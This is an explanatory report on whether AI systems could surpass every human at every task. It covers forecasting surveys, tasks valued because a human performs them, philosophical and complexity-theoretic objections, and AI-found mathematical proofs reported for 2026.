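# Whether AI could outperform any human at any task, and when it matters that the performer is human

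## What the claim says and what it leaves out

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already beat every human at some tasks, most famously chess, and the list has been growing quickly. Many people who study AI think nothing fundamental stops AI systems from surpassing every human at nearly every task. The word "nearly" allows for tasks that succeed, or have value, partly because a human performs them. A machine could produce exactly the same output and still fall short. The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), calls the goods these tasks produce "human-intrinsic". His example is a concert, which by its nature needs human performers even if robots can play the music equally well.

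In this report, the performer is the person or machine that carries out a task. The counterpart is the person on the other side of it, such as a patient, buyer, debtor, defendant or audience member.

### The claim in exact terms

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research project AI Impacts, contains the most careful wording of the claim. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when they expected various milestones. The most ambitious was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition settles some of the questions that people arguing about AI tend to confuse, and leaves others open.

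The phrase "than human workers" leaves open which workers are meant. Other researchers have used very different standards, sometimes under the same abbreviation. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a common definition of HLMI requires only that machines do most professions as well as a typical human, while "Top human-Expert Dominating AI" must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) used "the median human paid to do that task" as the standard and asked about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A machine could meet that standard in legal work and still do worse than almost half of practising lawyers.

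The claim that AI could surpass every human needs the higher bar. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of firms that employ both people and machines, has a compact way to write it. An AI is "supercompetent" if, in every productive domain *d*,

y_d^M > max_i y_d^i

where y_d^M is the machine's competence in that domain and y_d^i is the competence of human *i*. The maximum applies to each domain separately. The machine must beat the best surgeon at surgery and the best translator at translation, a standard that no single human meets either.

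*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a still higher standard. It reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts, such as tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It fixes the year because better tools make people more capable, which would otherwise keep raising the standard. This is more than the claim requires, since an AI could outperform every individual chemist and still do worse than the chemistry profession as a whole.

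Showing that an AI beats the best person is also hard. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. They use the 99th percentile as their top mark and are wary of the sample maximum, because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They add that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. Chess has a world ranking that identifies the person to beat, but there is no such ranking for consoling the bereaved.

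"Better and more cheaply" contains two tests, and a machine can pass one while failing the other. An AI that drafts better contracts than any lawyer, but uses $10,000 of computing on each, is the superior drafter and a poor bargain. Such a gap may not last long. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, at which rate a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. (Even a machine that passed both tests everywhere might leave some work to people because of comparative advantage, but that is a point about pay and not about ability.)

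Grace and colleagues also told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." For the narrower tasks in the same survey, they counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in under a year, whether or not it would choose to. A hospital might reject a machine surgeon because of law, insurance or habit, but that would not make the machine worse at surgery. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, likewise leaves deployment out of its criteria for general intelligence because legal, ethical and safety constraints are not technical ones.

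The claim is about tasks, and forecasts differ when the question is about whole occupations. Grace and colleagues asked 774 participants about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI. Yet respondents gave FAOL an even chance of arriving by 2116, about 70 years later than HLMI (2047), and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Thinking through particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver, may have shifted expectations, or some respondents may have read "automation" as adoption despite being instructed otherwise. People may also find it hard to think of a priest's or a nanny's job as a list of tasks without the human part, though the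 survey offers no way to check this.

### What the survey told respondents to ignore

Both definitions also include the instruction most directly relevant to the exceptions, which is that respondents should ignore aspects of the work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as "being accepted as a jury member".

A juror, for example, listens to testimony, weighs it, argues with the other jurors and votes. A machine might do all of this better than any person and still not be a juror, because courts seat only people. Under the instruction, respondents judge the listening, weighing and arguing, and disregard the requirement that jurors be human. A forecast of HLMI therefore doesn't show how many tasks have aspects like this or how much they matter, though it doesn't imply that there are none.

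The researchers who gave a date for full automation of labor had instructions to leave out any advantage that comes from the performer being human. Trammell suggests that one might question their date, or even rule out full automation from first principles, because some goods will always need human performers. But given those instructions, the forecast could be exactly right even if every concert hall still hired musicians.

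The instruction also leaves respondents to judge difficult cases themselves, because its only example is jury service. If a patient wants a human doctor, a researcher has to decide whether this reflects an intrinsic advantage of being human, which should be ignored, or a reaction to the machine's poor bedside manner, which better engineering could fix.

### Reasons to care who did it

The economist Daniel Susskind separates the outcome of a task, meaning what it achieves, from the process, meaning how the task gets done and by whom. People can value both, as when a visitor to the Sistine Chapel admires the ceiling and also the fact that a man painted it. Susskind divides the reasons for valuing a human process into preference reasons, where people want a human to do the task, and moral reasons, where they believe a human ought to do it. He admits that the line between the two can be unclear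 in practice.

Among the preference reasons, aesthetic ones concern the beauty people find in a thing because it came from a human hand or mind, and they extend to tailored suits and hand-brewed coffee. Achievement reasons concern the pleasure of watching people push against human limits. Susskind expects a race between two robots to interest people far less than a race between great athletes. Empathy reasons apply when people want somebody to feel what they feel. Susskind is more cautious about these than many of the professionals who cite empathy to defend their jobs. He argues that machines already understand people's emotional states well, in many cases better than people do, but have made no progress on feeling them. Much of the personal contact in working life was also just a means to an end. Many shoppers who dealt with a friendly cashier just wanted their groceries, and automated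 checkouts have taken over much of the cashier's work.

Philosophers give different moral reasons for requiring a human. Some hold that only a rational creature can exercise moral judgment, others that only a person can answer for a decision, and others that anyone who judges a human being should share that human's condition. Susskind asks whether each argument depends on results. If part of the case for a human judge is that humans explain their decisions more clearly, a machine that explains its decisions better defeats that part. An argument that gives no weight to results could still hold however much the technology improves, although Susskind suspects that few people will accept it once the difference in results becomes very large.

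In particular cases, it helps to ask where the requirement for a human comes from. Sometimes it comes from a rule of the activity. For example, a motorcycle can't win a marathon by crossing the line first. Often there is no rule, and the other party just prefers a person. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls the part of the economy where the human aspect is part of the good's value the "relational sector." Sometimes morality or law requires a human regardless of what the parties want, as with the juror. These requirements change in different ways. Organizers who let motorcycles into a marathon have started a different contest, and a legislature can repeal a statute, but a preference can fade one buyer at a time without anyone deciding anything. Laws also need scrutiny, since a statute that reserves work for humans may protect little besides a profession's income.

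### Separating human identity from quality

Preferences are the hardest of these to interpret, because a preference for humans may be only a guess about quality. Suppose Marta needs someone to prepare her tax return. Software costs $20 and an accountant costs $200. A mistake would cost her $5,000, and she believes the software makes one in 5% of returns and the accountant in 1%. Including the expected cost of mistakes, the software comes to $270 and the accountant to $250, so she hires the accountant and says she prefers to deal with a person. If the software's error rate then drops below 4.6%, it becomes the cheaper option, and at 1% its expected total is $70, against the accountant's $250. If she switches at that point, she had preferred the accountant only for the lower error rate. If she knows the error rates are equal and still pays the extra $180, she is paying for something besides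 accuracy, and the accountant's being human may be part of it.

People have both kinds of objections to AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a US survey in which objections based on performance declined when people imagined a better AI, while objections based on principle, such as those to AI clergy, remained.

Asking people what they like will not separate the two. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but no money changed hands. *Struggle Premium* offers the explanation that audiences use effort as a shortcut for judging quality. Marta does much the same. People also infer who made a work from how good they think it is. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed an online test in which people guessed whether humans or AI had made each of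 50 pictures. Respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favorite.

Researchers therefore use label experiments. They keep the output the same and change only what they tell people about its maker. If ratings of an identical painting fall when the label reads "AI", the painting cannot be the cause. But the label can still affect guesses about quality, because a rater who expects shoddy work from machines may look harder for flaws and find them. Its effect can also depend on what else participants think they are seeing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers presented identical Airbnb profiles as human-written or AI-written. The AI label reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of both. People had written all the profiles,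 so a design like this can measure the effect of the label but not that of the actual source.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, dealt with several of these problems at once. Their buyers tried a short computer game and then stated the most they would pay to play it instead of the plain game it came from, under a payment rule that gave them no reason to misstate the figure. Some of the games came from people working with an AI coding agent, and others from an AI on its own. One group of buyers did not know which was which (the Blind arm), and another did (the Disclosed arm). Call the extra amount that buyers offered for AI-designed games the AI premium. Then:

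preference for human makers = AI premium when blind − AI premium when disclosed

Any real difference in quality appears in both terms and cancels out. The premium was 6.8 cents when buyers weren't told whether a human or AI had designed the game and 6.0 cents when they were, a difference of 0.8 cents that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buyers had already tried the game, so the label added little information about its quality. Buyers who weren't told also couldn't distinguish the two kinds of game. They gave AI games a 59.3% chance of being human-designed and human games 58.2%. The evidence is narrow, since play lasted about a minute and prices were in cents. Conlon and Schwardmann allow that buyers might show a preference when they and the maker are familiar with each other, even if a label alone doesn't produce one.

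### The objection from redefinition

A skeptic can reply that the exceptions are trivial, because adding the words "done by a human" to any task makes it impossible for a machine. Multiplication, for example, becomes multiplication done by a human. This would make the claim about AI false for every task without teaching us anything.

The skeptic is right about multiplication, since almost nobody would pay more for a correct answer because a person had worked it out. But a defender of the claim can also redefine a task, for example by reducing a concert to its sound waves and then claiming that machines have mastered concerts. Because either side can describe a task to suit its case, the test has to be how people respond when they find out who the performer was. A fan who learns that nobody sang the song may want a refund. A defendant may refuse to accept a sentence that software passed, and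 a widow may stop feeling comforted by a letter of condolence once she knows a program wrote it. An exception is substantial when people would pay, obey, trust or feel differently even though the output is the same, however the task is worded. This is a matter of degree, and counterparts may care a great deal, a little or not at all.

Trammell raises a more troublesome version of the objection. He points out that every product line is unique and that buyers will pay extra for champagne from Champagne or ale brewed by Trappist monks, yet new drinks have still gained market share. Human performers might likewise command a premium but still lose market share to substitutes that are better in every other respect. He grants that entertainment may be different, because people already spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch bots.

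## The argument that no fundamental barrier exists

The case that machines could outdo people at everything outside these exceptions starts from the fact that people, who are physical things, can do the tasks at all. It goes like this:

1. A physical system, the brain together with the rest of the body, produces every human ability.
2. Nothing known in physics reserves those abilities for living tissue.
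3. So machines can in principle match any human ability.
4. Human brains and bodies fall short of what physics allows, because they evolved under limits that engineers don't share.
5. So machines can in principle surpass every human at any task that leaves room for improvement and doesn't depend on the performer being human.

Someone could accept that machines can match people and still doubt that they can surpass them. The conclusion is only that such machines are possible in principle, meaning that no law of nature or logic rules them out. That could be true even if nobody ever builds one.

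### The brain as an existence proof

In this argument, the brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, just as birds showed that something heavier than air could fly before anyone knew how to build an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument in three premises. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts and interactions follow laws. The second is that people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior. The third is that a successful emulation would be an AI of at least human level. He supports the second premise by arguing that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that doing so is enough to emulate any machine.

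Nobody would choose to build a useful AI by emulating a brain particle by particle, but the argument only requires that this be possible. One possible route is enough to show that no barrier blocks every route. Chalmers is writing about the brain, but he thinks every organ is a machine in this sense, so similar reasoning applies to a surgeon's hands. A simulated hand can't hold a scalpel, though, so physical work would require real motors and sensors as good as muscle and skin.

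One way to reject the argument is to hold that something nonphysical does part of the brain's work. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for the strong form that this objection needs, though he doesn't consider the question entirely settled. Alan Turing (1950) believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and that anyone who accepted it might have to give up the idea that human bodies simply follow known physical laws. The evidence for telepathy has not held up, but Turing was right that the physical premise is empirical and that a sufficiently strange discovery could overturn it.

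Chalmers has a second argument, based on evolution rather than emulation. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Turing had made the same comparison when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. An experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a mutation that would fix it, instead of waiting for a random one.

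This argument is less convincing about how hard it would be to build such an AI. As Chalmers acknowledges, evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck to produce intelligence. Anyone who asks how hard that was must live on a planet where it happened, so evolution's success on Earth is poor evidence that the process is easy to repeat. But engineers can still study the brain as a working example, however lucky its origin was.

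### From matching to surpassing

A method that matches human intelligence won't necessarily surpass it. Chalmers points out that improving a brain emulation only makes it more faithful to the brain, and beyond some point extra fidelity adds no intelligence. Surpassing humans takes what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't obviously extendible, but machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. A skeptic could reply that humans are already at the peak of possible intelligence, or that they can't build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers can't rule out either possibility but finds neither very plausible.

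Speed is the simplest of several more specific reasons to expect machines to outperform people. Turing noted that the machine parts of his day that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster. An emulated engineer running a thousand times faster than the original would do a year of thinking in under nine hours. Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as greater intelligence, but speed improves performance at any task with a deadline. It helps less when the work depends on slow physical processes, as when a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

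Machines are also easy to copy. Every new surgeon spends years learning what the previous generation already knew, whereas a trained AI system can run on a second computer as soon as someone has copied the files. Copies can then divide up a problem. To show what people gain from doing this, Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest that used Brier scores, on which 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. Teams beat individuals with comparable training by 0.05 to 0.10 at the end of the first year and by 0.02 to 0.08 at the end of the second, even though team members probably had to read much of the same material separately and could share what they learned only as fast as they could write and read. Sotala suggests that an AI could run many streams of attention at once and pool the results more directly.

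Memory may give machines another advantage. According to research by the psychologist Gary Klein that Sotala reviews, people simulating events in their heads tend to manage about three causal factors and six changes of state. Computer models can handle tens of thousands of variables. But Sotala warns against treating human working memory like computer memory. Adding memory chips to an emulated brain would not let it hold more in mind, because the limit may come from how well the brain separates relevant information from irrelevant. Engineers would need a better design as well as more hardware.

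Evolution also placed limits on brains. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, neurons signal slowly and somewhat unreliably, and as a brain grows, wiring takes up a larger share of its volume. Sotala argues that these constraints have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. Returns to intelligence probably diminish sharply at some level, but it would be a coincidence if that were the level the human pelvis and diet permit.

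Greater ability continues to bring greater achievement, at least within the human range. Sotala cites a fifty-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans that compared people within the top 1% of ability. In the lowest quarter of that group, 20% earned doctorates and 0.4% got tenure at a leading US university. In the highest quarter, the figures were 32% and 3%. Among people selected for one-in-10,000 ability, 19% held patents, against 7.5% of the highest quarter and about 1% of the general population. Careers are an imperfect measure, since doctorates, tenure and patents depend on more than ability. The figures also cover only humans, so they can't show what happens beyond the human range. But if the benefits of ability were running out near the top of that range, one would expect these groups to look more alike.

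The claim that AI could surpass every human doesn't depend on an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that are better than people at designing machines design still better ones, and so on. Chalmers describes how this process might fizzle out, if a 10% increase in intelligence allows only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would level off at about 21%, so a process that started level with the best human would still end well ahead.

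The claim also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, because Chalmers shows that the argument can use separate capacities, such as programming or a particular kind of reasoning. This suits a claim about tasks, though progress in one capacity may not carry over to others. He thinks the ability to do science is more likely than the ability to be happy to rise along with the ability to design machines.

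### Gödel's theorem

Turing thought that most claims that machines would never do certain things were generalizations from existing machines. People had seen thousands of machines, nearly all ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and concluded that machines had to be like that. An argument that no future machine could exceed some limit needs a firmer basis, and several writers have looked for one in mathematical logic.

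In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system powerful enough to express arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. For a system *F*, he showed how to construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "*F* cannot prove *G*." If *F* is consistent, it can't prove *G*, so *G* is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that *G* is true, while a machine that works by the rules of *F* can never prove it, so the mathematician is not that machine. Since the same construction works for any machine of this kind, Lucas concluded that the mathematician is not a machine at all. The physicist Roger Penrose later used similar reasoning to argue that human thinking relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

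The argument's weak point is that the mathematician can see only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, which a sufficiently strong *F* can prove too. To assert *G* itself, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. It's hard to see how anyone would know that about a program complicated enough to reproduce a mathematician's reasoning.

Turing answered a version of the argument eleven years before Lucas published his. He stated it using his own result that for any digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, there are yes-or-no questions that it will either get wrong or never answer. He replied that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. He also thought that catching out one machine was no reason to feel superior to all machines, because another machine may be able to answer the question.

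People can face a similar problem. Suppose somebody asks Anna, "Will you answer no to this question?" and allows her only yes or no. If she says no, she has answered no, so the right answer was yes. If she says yes, she hasn't answered no, so the right answer was no. Her friend Ben, who is no cleverer than she is, can watch her stay silent and correctly say that she won't answer no, because the question is about her answer and not his.

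Even a sound version of the argument would show only that conventional computers can't equal human mathematicians. Chalmers notes that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system. If the brain uses some special quantum process, engineers could in principle build a device that uses it too. The argument would also have no obvious bearing on translation or surgery. And if the theorem did limit computers in the kind of mathematics people do, it would be odd that AI systems have been settling famous open problems.

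### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a different case in 1972, based on how experts work. Skilled people mostly respond to a situation as a whole, using know-how they can't spell out, rather than following rules. AI programs at the time consisted largely of explicit rules and symbols, so Dreyfus concluded that they couldn't reproduce such skill.

Turing had considered a cruder form of this idea. Drivers stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault might show both together, and no rulebook could cover every such case. He agreed that complete rules of conduct are impossible, but denied that this makes people any less mechanical. People follow rules of conduct consciously, whereas laws of behavior govern their bodies whether or not they know it, as when a man squeaks if pinched. He also argued that failing to find such laws doesn't show that there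 are none. To illustrate this, he described a small program he had written that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would do with a number they hadn't tried.

A case that Sotala takes from Klein makes expert intuition look less mysterious. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was strangely quiet and much hotter than a small fire should have made it. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He couldn't say why he had given the order, and at first put it down to extrasensory perception. Klein's explanation is that the lieutenant had automatically compared the scene with the patterns of many earlier fires, and it didn't fit.

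If tacit skill is largely learned pattern recognition, a machine can acquire it in the same general way, without anyone writing down the rules. Sotala's example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It learned which board patterns tend to lead to victory by studying human games and playing against itself, and some of its moves struck watching professionals as creative. Turing had also expected this, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

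Dreyfus's argument is therefore a good one against writing rules by hand, which AI developers have mostly stopped doing. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus allowed that the brain may be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. A more practical limit is that learning needs feedback. Sotala reproduces a list of professions in which even experienced people perform poorly, including clinical psychologists and parole officers, and attributes this partly to how seldom they find out whether they were right. A machine learning the same work could also get too little feedback, but the human standard it has to beat in such fields is not very high.

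### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer will have human-level general intelligence. In their view, human intelligence is a capacity of the nervous system, a complex system that constantly changes and interacts with its surroundings. Computers can only run mathematical models, they argue, and nobody can write equations that model such a system well enough to reproduce its behavior.

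Doing someone's job doesn't require predicting exactly what that person would do. Turing made this point about the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities instead of digits. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what the analyser would print, but it could give the right sort of answer. If asked for the value of pi, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a translator's colleagues can translate without being able to predict the exact sentence she would write, and a translation program doesn't have to predict it either.

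Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a conversation can always go somewhere new, so no sample of past conversations represents future ones. That is a real difficulty for any system that learns from records. But people also have only their own pasts to learn from, and they cope by adjusting as they go. One would have to show that machines can't adjust to prove that the difficulty is a barrier.

If the argument about modeling were sound, nobody could make an exact working copy of an individual mind, including by uploading it to a computer. We also couldn't use emulation to show that machines can match people. But the argument would not show that a machine with a quite different design must perform worse.

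### The claim that learning to be human-like is intractable

A more recent objection comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires as it gets larger. A problem is intractable if the computing it needs grows so fast that large cases are impractical to solve. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that creating AI with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable in this sense.

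They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behavior, and has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation, B_s is the set of behaviors that count as human-like in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviors. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is how often a program would succeed by picking behaviors at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny and can shrink, though not too quickly, as the situations' size *n* increases. Ingenia's program therefore only has to do slightly better than chance, and the theorem is that even this is intractable.

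The proof connects Ingenia's task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody receives samples of data, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program predicts them appreciably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true, but deciding which is known to be intractable. If Ingenia had a method that worked for her task, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so her task must be intractable too.

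In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) finds a gap in the last step. The informal description says the data are pairs of situations and human behavior, but the formal proof allows data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Solving Perfect-vs-Chance requires a method that works on arbitrary data, while Ingenia's method needs to work only on data from humans, whose behavior is highly structured. Records of human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

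Guerzhoy shows that the gap matters by applying the proof to a different task. Replacing "human-like cognition" with "recognizing the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of labeled photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet computers learned to do it years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The proof establishes only that no learning method works on every possible source of data, which computer scientists had known for decades.

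Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms, and the output of some algorithms is practically impossible to learn from examples, so perhaps some part of human behavior is unlearnable. He doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is small. If they use pen and paper, the written steps can go into the training data and may make learning easier. Leaving the steps out can make the problem impossible, but for an uninteresting reason, since no human or machine can predict the message that a person will produce with a secret random key.

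Learning systems succeed when their built-in assumptions suit the data, and Guerzhoy allows that people may never find assumptions that suit human behavior as a whole. He concludes only that nobody has shown that doing so is mathematically impossible, and he doesn't claim to have proved it possible.

Developers train today's language models largely on records of what people have written. A repaired proof would mean that this approach could not produce human-like behavior in general with any practical amount of computing. Even so, a machine can outperform people without resembling them, as AlphaGo did when it beat Lee Sedol without needing to predict his moves.

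### Doing it without feeling it

In *The human biological advantage over AI*, William Stewart (2024) objects that people have a lasting advantage because they have a central nervous system, which he thinks engineers can neither manufacture nor simulate. This system lets people feel fear and love through the whole body. He believes a being must be able to suffer to fully understand what its actions do to others, and therefore to develop a trustworthy ethics. He compares an AI that behaves with perfect empathy to a psychopath who has learned to imitate it.

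Stewart accepts that machines may become "more capable than humans on almost every measure". His argument is about who should be in charge, and most of it is compatible with AI surpassing every human at nearly every task.

One part of Stewart's argument does predict a difference in behavior. He expects an AI's kindness to be unreliable because the system would drop it as soon as a calculation favored something else. This could be true of some systems. But feeling is only one thing that can keep behavior steady, and it works imperfectly in people, who feel love and pity and still commit murder. Stewart would need to show that nothing else could keep behavior steady, but he mostly describes how well feeling does it.

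The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised a related objection in 1949, when he said he would not accept that a machine equaled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. In reply, Turing imagined questioning the machine about its poem. The machine explains that "a spring day" wouldn't scan in place of "a summer's day", and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if the machine could keep giving answers like these, Jefferson would no longer dismiss it as a simple trick. Other people couldn't meet a requirement to prove they have feelings either, since nobody can directly check what anyone else feels.

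The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that a system could behave exactly as a person does and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he points out that whether AI could outperform humans doesn't depend on who is right. If intelligence means what a system can do, a machine with no inner life could still be far more intelligent than any human.

The claim that machines cannot do a task requires different evidence from the claim that they can do it but would not feel anything. Someone who makes the first claim about medical diagnosis should expect the machine to miss more tumors, while someone who makes the second can accept that it finds every tumor. The absence of feeling may still matter to a patient who wants a doctor's sympathy, but it is not a flaw in the machine's diagnostic skill. Feeling is also different from being human, so a machine that could feel would satisfy a patient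 who wanted real sympathy but not one who wanted a fellow human being.

### What remains open

This argument doesn't provide a date, and people who accept some version of it have made predictions that differ by decades. Turing expected that by about 2000, an average questioner in the imitation game would correctly identify the computer no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Chalmers cites other predictions by the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 forecast a machine far more intelligent than any human by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1996 expected runaway machine intelligence by 2021 but later abandoned that estimate. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

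The argument also leaves cost open, since an emulation could be possible but too expensive for anyone to run. It doesn't show that present methods are enough either, and it would hold even if they stopped improving, because the brain is already an arrangement of matter that can do what people do. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and he expected machine learning, artificial evolution or brain emulation to be more likely to succeed than writing an AI's program directly.

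Some tasks have limits that apply to every performer. Perfect play at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) guarantees only a draw, so a machine can at best match a careful ten-year-old. Prediction has limits too. In weather forecasting, small errors in measuring today's conditions grow as the forecast runs forward. If those errors double every two days, even a much more intelligent forecaster would need measurements twice as precise to forecast two days further ahead with the same accuracy, and about a thousand times as precise to forecast twenty days further.

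Sotala accepts these limits but doubts that people are close to them. The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other forecasters predicted events 100 days away, probably without considering vastly more factors. Predictability also depends on who is predicting and with what tools; weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. A performer that can't foresee a shock may still respond to it better than anyone else. The best forecasters showed no ability to predict events like the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Sotala notes that they could predict the likely consequences of such an event, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with military action.

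## Mathematics, research and other computer-based work

Tests against the best people are needed to show how close machines have come to surpassing them, because an argument in principle can't. Mathematics offers the clearest test, since a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. Open problems also remove the need to identify the best mathematician, because no mathematician has solved them.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

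In the fall of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published peer-reviewed work at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. They asked about two general milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), and about when 39 specific tasks would become feasible for AI. Each respondent saw four of the tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

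Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half estimated the chance that it would be reached within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

The first way of asking implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second implied the same chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 is based on both, weighted equally. The 2022 survey, a year earlier, had given a date of 2060, only one year different from the 2016 survey's.

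The 70-year gap between HLMI in 2047 and FAOL in 2116 may be a larger effect of the same kind. Grace and colleagues also point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. People may also picture physical work when they think about occupations but not tasks. Neither difference seems large enough to add 70 years, and the gap is a good reason to treat any single date from the survey as very rough.

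Respondents expected mathematics to take a long time to automate. Before answering the FAOL question, they named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, compared with 77 for the sciences and 56 for health practitioners. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. They expected it to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That is three years after they expected machines to outperform people at every task.

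### The open problems solved in 2026

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-found proof that solves a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The proof shows that its speed can become infinite after a finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, a single agent would have needed about a century.

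Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but controversial. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much credit people deserve for the idea, but not whether the proof is correct.

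A result from earlier in the summer is much easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as a rule that uses polynomials to turn three numbers into three others. Each map has a determinant that measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026 someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. To verify a counterexample, it's enough to calculate the determinant and find two inputs that the map sends to the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) noted that this check is extremely quick but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

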